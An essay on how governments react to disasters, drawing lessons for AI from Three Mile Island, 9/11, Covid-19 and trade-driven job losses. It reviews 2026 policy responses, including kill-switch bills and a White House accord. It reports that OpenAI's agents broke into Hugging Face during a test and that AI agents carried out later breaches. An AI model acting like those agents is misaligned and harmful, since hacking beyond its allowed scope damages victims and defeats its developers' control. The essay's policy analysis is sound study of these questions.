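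Orders for new reactors had already collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, because demand for electricity had slowed and construction costs had risen. The accident probably made it harder for orders to recover, but dozens of reactors already under construction still opened afterwards. Birkland found that the accident led to fewer concrete results than the oil spill, because its effects were hard to see and nuclear politics was already polarised.

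After 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in 45 days. It could act that fast because the Justice Department had been asking for some of the act's surveillance powers since the 1990s. Within another month, Congress moved airport security from private contractors to a new federal agency.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is another example of a ready proposal, although Iraq's government hadn't carried out the September 11 attacks. Some US officials had wanted to topple that government before the attacks. This fits Kingdon's account, in which people who already have a solution look for a problem to attach it to. A forecaster should therefore look at everything influential people already want, including proposals that have little to do with the disaster.

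### Relief from Covid-19, but little prevention

Covid-19 doesn't fit Birkland's definition well, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. But DeLeo and colleagues found that it still took over the agenda, and Congress passed 11 laws in response by the autumn of 2020. The first was signed two days after it was introduced. Problems can therefore get as much attention as a sudden disaster if the numbers get worse quickly enough.

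Income support came quickly partly because the government could use systems it already had. The CARES Act of March 2020 added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Officials chose a flat amount because many states' old computers couldn't easily calculate a percentage of each person's wages. Congress could also send people money without deciding who was to blame. This suggests that if AI raised unemployment very fast, governments might help people long before they agreed on the cause.

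Efforts to prevent the next pandemic went much worse. DeLeo and colleagues found that none of the 11 laws aimed to prevent a similar crisis. The Biden administration later proposed about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, about 1.5% of the cost of the CARES Act, but Congress dropped the proposal.

The most disputed risk comes from gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2014, accidents involving anthrax, bird flu and smallpox led the US government to stop some of this work, according to Evans and Muldoon (2021). The government acted even though nobody had died. The accidents had happened in its own laboratories, so the cause was clear, and officials could withhold research funding without a new law.

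A shock can affect policy years later, once the politics change. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that most scientists still think the virus behind Covid-19 probably spread naturally from animals, while several US agencies favour a laboratory leak, with low or moderate confidence. The science was still unsettled when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, but an election had put people in power who already blamed a laboratory.

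### Jobs lost to Chinese imports

Job losses to Chinese imports are the closest precedent for slow displacement by AI. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared parts of the United States whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age adults with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Household wage income fell by about $550 a year per adult, while government payments rose by only about $58 a person, of which 23 cents came from the federal programme for workers displaced by trade.

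"Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s" (Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Price, 2016) estimates that Chinese competition eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That averages 14,000 to 17,000 a month, or about 1% of ordinary layoffs. Some towns lost their main employer, but a politician watching the national figures would have seen little sign of the losses.

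Voters did respond to import competition. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and therefore the presidency. In Britain, which voted to leave the European Union by just under four points, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that support for leaving was about two percentage points higher in regions where import competition was one standard deviation greater.

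Automation seems to have had similar effects. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers reduces the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen calculated that Clinton would have won the same three states if robot use had not grown in the years before the election.

One calculation found that imports decided the 2016 election, and another found that robots did. Both could be right, because Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined total of only about 78,000 votes, and many influences could each have been enough to change the result. The studies are better evidence that job losses change votes than that any one cause put Trump in office.

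These losses would have been far too small and slow to meet the threshold for a large shock to jobs. Even 2.4 million people are only about 1.6% of the labour force, and the losses were spread over 12 years. So AI could change politics without first causing a large shock to jobs.

The government's strongest response was the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found that the tariffs did not noticeably raise employment in the industries they protected, while foreign retaliation reduced employment in farming. Yet people in the protected areas became more likely to vote for Trump. Politicians can therefore gain from an action that doesn't solve the problem.

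### The debate about warning shots

A warning shot is a limited AI disaster that alerts people to the possibility of a worse one. People who fear that advanced AI will kill everyone have long debated whether a warning shot would make governments restrict advanced AI.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous lc, argues that a major AI disaster would lead to heavy restrictions on AI research. Its main precedent is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which, in lc's view, regulation made new US reactors hopelessly uneconomic. Covid-19 is a bad precedent, lc argues, because people treat pandemics as natural, whereas they could blame a company for an AI disaster. If the media could blame an AI laboratory for millions of deaths, lc would expect a near shutdown of AI research. Just Security makes a similar argument about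 nuclear power, which more than half of Americans supported in the early 1970s, before the accident.

The cases support lc's point about blame better than the example of nuclear power. Congress acted against Exxon and al-Qaeda, but struggled to act where people disagreed about who was responsible. A commenter on the post objects that regulators restricted civilian nuclear power while military programmes carried on. Governments could likewise restrict companies' AI products while their armed forces continued to develop AI.

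Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, took the opposite view in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He had told fellow campaigners in 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He argued that if governments couldn't agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed millions, they wouldn't agree on AI. Enormous economic interests favour AI, whereas only a few researchers wanted gain-of-function work to continue.

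Soares's example shows that harm alone isn't enough to make a government act. But the origin of Covid-19 was in doubt, so the example is weaker evidence about how governments would respond to a disaster that AI had plainly caused. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Soares that governments can fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one, so a single failure doesn't prove much. He suggested perhaps a 10% chance that governments would handle the risk from AI sensibly.

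Another reply supports Soares's point about economic interests. The commenter recalled research by Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, finding that bans are easy when nobody really wants what is being banned. Countries could ban the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer because companies had good substitutes. An AI model that many businesses rely on would be much harder to ban than one that few people use.

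*Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) adds that a shock helps only people who have already prepared for it. The Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Patriot Act support this well. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that people will learn the wrong lesson, because any disaster that leaves survivors will probably come from a fairly weak AI system. After an attack with an AI-designed disease, for example, companies might say they need to build better AI for defence even faster.

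That is a serious problem for someone trying to prevent superintelligent AI. It matters less for shocks from AI below human level, where the law may need to prevent the disaster itself. If criminals used AI to shut down hospitals, better hospital security would be a sensible response even if it did nothing about superintelligence.

Others reply that politicians may act without a disaster, because AI that could kill everyone would kill them too. Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison. Albert Einstein warned Franklin Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, six years before anyone had exploded one. Roosevelt took the warning seriously, but he responded by having one built. The United States proposed international control in 1946, the Soviet Union refused, and the two countries began an arms race. They agreed on a direct communications link and a ban on nuclear tests above ground only after the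 Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Leaders may act early on a technology if they fear it could kill them, but if they fear a rival more, they will probably build it faster. Fear for their lives is little help in predicting how they will respond to unemployment or fraud, which rarely endanger politicians personally but can lose them an election.

Companies can also respond to a warning shot. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, commented that he mainly hopes one would change the behaviour of AI companies that already worry about the risks. The nuclear industry set a precedent by creating its own safety inspectorate within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident. Companies can both act and reverse their decisions faster than Congress can.

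### Acting is different from acting well

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but it frightened Americans, and within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education. *Warning Shots*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its level before the launch, and describes the response as "a sprint" rather than restraint. Similarly, if people blamed an AI disaster on a foreign government, they might well demand more AI for defence.

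Governments can also restrict the wrong thing. Scientists told Undark that changing US policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses (*The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, 2024). A hurried AI law could similarly burden medical researchers without covering the kind of AI agent that caused the trouble.

Some responses don't last. The $600 supplement to unemployment benefit expired after four months, and the government lifted the 2014 pause on virus research after three years. A powerful industry can challenge even rules that have lasted for decades if they obstruct its plans. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes AI companies pressing for faster approval of nuclear power, which they hope will supply another 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028.

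Forecasts can seem inconsistent when they are about different kinds of action. In the discussion of Soares's post, Thomas Larsen gave an 80% chance that after a warning shot the world would put more resources into AI safety and develop AI more cautiously. Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan ready, and a 35% chance that they would then have enough influence to get it carried out, which makes the chance of both 17.5%. Larsen's forecast doesn't require anyone to carry out a particular plan, so he isn't necessarily more optimistic than Lifland.

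A useful forecast therefore names the action and sets a deadline, such as "within 18 months, Congress will require AI companies to pay for damage their agents cause". It should also give separate probabilities for relief, restriction and faster development, because a government may do all three. The past cases suggest different responses to each kind of AI shock:

| Shock | Most likely quick response | Main obstacle to restricting AI |
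|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Extra unemployment benefit, if unemployment rises fast | People disagree about the cause, and employers save money |
| Breaches | Emergency repairs and orders to important companies | Attackers may be abroad, and AI's part is hard to prove |
| Weapons | Police powers and controls on materials | Researchers want the same AI for medicine and defence |
| Politics | Investigations and rules on fabricated recordings | The winners have little reason to question the result |

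Governments seem most likely to impose strict limits on AI over weapons, provided investigators can show that a model helped. They seem least likely to do so over slow job losses, even though these may change more votes.

A forecaster should lower the probability of a new law if nobody has introduced a serious bill within a few months, because attention is fading, and raise it again if similar events keep happening. DeLeo and colleagues cite research which found that several disasters in a row can create an opportunity for new policy, while one alone tends not to.

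## What governments did after the events of 2026

A wave of breaches was forecast to lead governments to make emergency repairs and give orders to important companies. Governments did rush to repair their websites in October 2026, but they gave AI companies few orders. By early December, the US government had asked these companies to do a lot but had required little, and Congress had passed no AI safety law. New binding rules came mainly from California and from towns that voted to limit data centres.

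A law or regulation carries a penalty for anyone who ignores it, while a company that breaks a voluntary accord may lose only its reputation. A bill has no legal force until it passes, and officials can ignore a senator's letter.

### The White House

The US government already had a voluntary system for testing AI models when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In the White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, Trump told officials to prioritise defending national security computers and asked developers to show the government their advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft had set that period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The administration kept its testing framework secret. In September advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it in Americans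 for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), but he had not done so by mid-October.

The summer's incidents did not persuade Trump that AI needed new rules. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he also called the alarm a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Republican Speaker of the House said AI companies "can self-police". A week later Trump promised not to stifle the industry's growth, though he said the Justice Department would "rein things in" if necessary. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, points out that Trump didn't say which law the department would use or where he would draw the line. Trump and the Speaker both said they feared losing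 the lead to China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested relying on lawsuits. He told Congress that developers should be liable for what they build, and that the government shouldn't give them the exemption he said they wanted. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful only if victims can prove who harmed them. That would be fairly easy for Hugging Face, because OpenAI has said its agents were responsible, but much harder for most victims of October's breaches.

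On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the companies promised to monitor their AI's capabilities, work with outside auditors and set up independent committees to oversee the staff who run the controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

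The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the January date. These dates make a broken promise easier to spot, but each company still hires its own auditor. A staff member at METR told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, however, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that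 self-regulation can work if companies collaborate with the government and others.

In October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that delayed.

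On 12 November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI attacks without fear of legal trouble. CNA notes that a 2015 law already gives companies some legal protection when they monitor digital threats and share information about them, but the law expires in December. If Congress lets it lapse, companies will have more reason not to report attacks.

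The government's notice of 2 December on hardening critical systems is mainly about encryption, though it sounds like a response to October's attacks. The NSA advised agencies to move to stronger methods, while three agencies said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The statement sets no timelines or technical requirements (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026)). It builds on an order Trump signed in June, which gives federal agencies until 2035 to change their encryption, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*.

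The administration did issue binding AI-related rules in November, but they were about China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later the department put seven Southeast Asian companies on a trade blacklist. These steps came during a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales and had little to do with the breaches.

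### Congress

Members of Congress reacted to the Hugging Face breach within days. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

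| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations |
| Main duties | Keep the ability to shut systems down; report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents and undergo independent audits |
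| Emergency power | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | The Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use |
| Status in early December | In a House committee | Trahan is rewriting it |

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order would owe up to $20 million a day. But the act might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

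The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers unreleased models only when there is "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A break-in with no published loss would be hard to describe that way.

Most of the dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released seven weeks earlier, before the breach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes that draft.

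The dispute over state AI laws began before 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In Utah, a Republican's AI safety bill failed after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

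Technology companies want one national standard because state laws can conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, gives the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they need to do it. His group also claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That claim is less convincing, because $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objects to blocking state rules for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

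On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which the bill would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. By 1 December Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. The summer's incidents may have made it harder to defend blocking state rules, but the election probably mattered more, since Trahan published her outline about four months after the Hugging Face breach but only 16 days after her party won control of Congress.

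Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, linked their demands directly to the attacks. In an October letter, they asked the administration for federal safety standards, independent testing of models and more use of AI for defence (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). On 18 November, after the PHP flaws took government websites offline, they wrote again to ask for faster work on defensive tools and security standards for AI agents. The letters aren't binding, but they show that at least one Republican senator wants more than a voluntary accord.

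Other bills would go further. Two would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI's risks.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Trump can veto their bills, and overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there.

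Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, told AP that he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV. A law requiring AI companies to report incidents therefore seems possible in 2027. Congress seems unlikely to override a Trump veto of a bill creating a power to shut AI systems down.

### What voters were angry about

On 3 November voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites 44 restrictions that passed in November, while Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) gives Ballotpedia's full-year figure of 46 out of 47 decided measures. These limits are binding, but they regulate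 buildings rather than AI models. Many apply only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days.

In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, for the widely quoted total of 56%. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say the question was about data centres, while Crowell & Moring say it was about AI and data centres. Either way, the poll result doesn't show how many voters cared about AI itself. Nazzaro and Frazin also report that voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

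A survey of 1,000 adults in August gives a better idea of people's reasons. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words, they mentioned:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
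| Distrust of AI or the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Local costs and environmental harm therefore seem to have mattered most. The article doesn't list job losses as a separate reason. Those who distrust AI may include people worried about safety, and more people may have had that worry by November, since the survey was done before October's attacks. But anger over electricity bills helped Democrats win two seats on Georgia's utility commission in 2025, before any of these incidents (AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers*, 2025).

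Some people may have voted against data centres because they fear AI will take their jobs, and a data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who think it will help society are more open to them. This supports the idea that wider fears about AI played a part, though a dispute over a local data centre could also turn people against AI.

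It is unclear how much opposition to data centres helped Democrats. The August survey found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic than others of the same party and ideology. But they may also have disliked Trump for reasons the survey didn't measure, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". The issue would have had to change a lot of votes to decide a race with that margin.

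On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would direct federal regulators to protect customers from the electricity costs of data centres. None of the AI safety bills had comparable support. Senators worried about the unpopularity of data centres could vote for the electricity bill without taking a position on whether AI is dangerous.

### States and other countries

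California went further than the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed dozens of AI-related bills in September and brought forward laws to register auditors and set standards for them. After the attacks, he also convened a panel of experts. On 18 November, the panel recommended that state officials be able to shut down a dangerous AI system if its developer refuses to act. It also recommended requiring independent tests and cutting the deadline for companies to report critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators couldn't introduce bills to enact these recommendations until 7 December.

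Newsom may run for president, so he benefits from the contrast with Trump. But Xavier Becerra, who will succeed him as governor, has also promised to work for a shutdown power and better incident reporting.

The same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it liable for its agents' attacks. Bessent had recommended this kind of pressure, and it didn't require a new law. If the state wins, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents well before Congress acts.

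Britain announced on 12 October that it would explore strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks. It will also look at ways to report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Such reports could be useful because most incidents so far have caused limited damage, and an attack that nearly closes a hospital may reveal the same weakness as one that does close it. But the bill dates from 2025, and the government has yet to work out any new measures.

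The European Union already had stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the EU's AI Act. Legislators set that date when they passed the law in 2024, so these powers are not a response to the summer's attacks. South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026, also before the attacks.

### Job losses

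Governments did much less about job losses. In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed a fund to help pay for retraining and for grants to employers that keep their staff. He and Rounds also back a commission to recommend ways for Congress to help workers. Congress had approved neither by early December. With US unemployment at 4.1%, it had little reason to pass the kind of emergency relief it gave during Covid-19.

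States have mostly regulated how employers use AI. California now bars employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone, although Governor Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in October 2025. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

Rules like these can protect people from unfair decisions, but they don't preserve many jobs. A manager can review an AI system's list of people to dismiss and still dismiss everyone on it. A ban on automated firing also doesn't help graduates who can't get hired, and the evidence so far suggests that AI affects jobs mainly by reducing hiring. Newsom's panel considered only catastrophic risks, not job losses.

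### How much the shocks changed

The attacks clearly led to some of these actions, but others were already under way.

| Action | Under way before the July breach? | Status in early December | Influence of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Bill in committee | Strong |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a draft | Bill under revision | Probably some |
| White House accord | No | Voluntary | Probably strong |
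| California's shutdown power | No | Recommendation | Strong |
| California's case against OpenAI | No | In court | Strong |
| Changes to Britain's bill | No, but the bill was | Government is exploring them | Probably strong |
| EU fines for AI developers | Yes | Binding | None |
| Local limits on data centres | Local opposition was | Mostly binding | Probably little |

Apart from California's lawsuit, the government actions most closely linked to the attacks have the least legal force. Most of the binding actions rest on older laws or respond to other grievances. Trump signed the accord eight days after promising not to stifle AI, but it was a smaller change than that timing suggests because it left companies to regulate themselves, as the Republican Speaker had wanted.

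The attacks may have helped stop governments from weakening existing rules. Before July, the administration had shortened its early access to new models, Colorado had weakened its AI law, and Utah's bill had died. Since then, Trahan has given up on overriding stronger state laws, and California has considered stricter ones. The election probably explains part of this shift, because Democrats gained power just as public concern about AI was rising.

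For the Hugging Face breach, the answers to most of the five questions for forecasting a government's response favored new rules. The breach was sudden, AI was plainly the cause, OpenAI was responsible, and members of Congress already had a draft bill. But it caused little visible harm, the AI industry would bear much of the cost of new rules, and the president opposed them. The five questions cover harm and cost but not the president's opposition, so a forecaster also has to ask whether anyone who can block a law opposes it.

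The breach could still lead to a federal law. Congress took 17 months to pass one after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and at that pace it would pass an AI law in December 2027.
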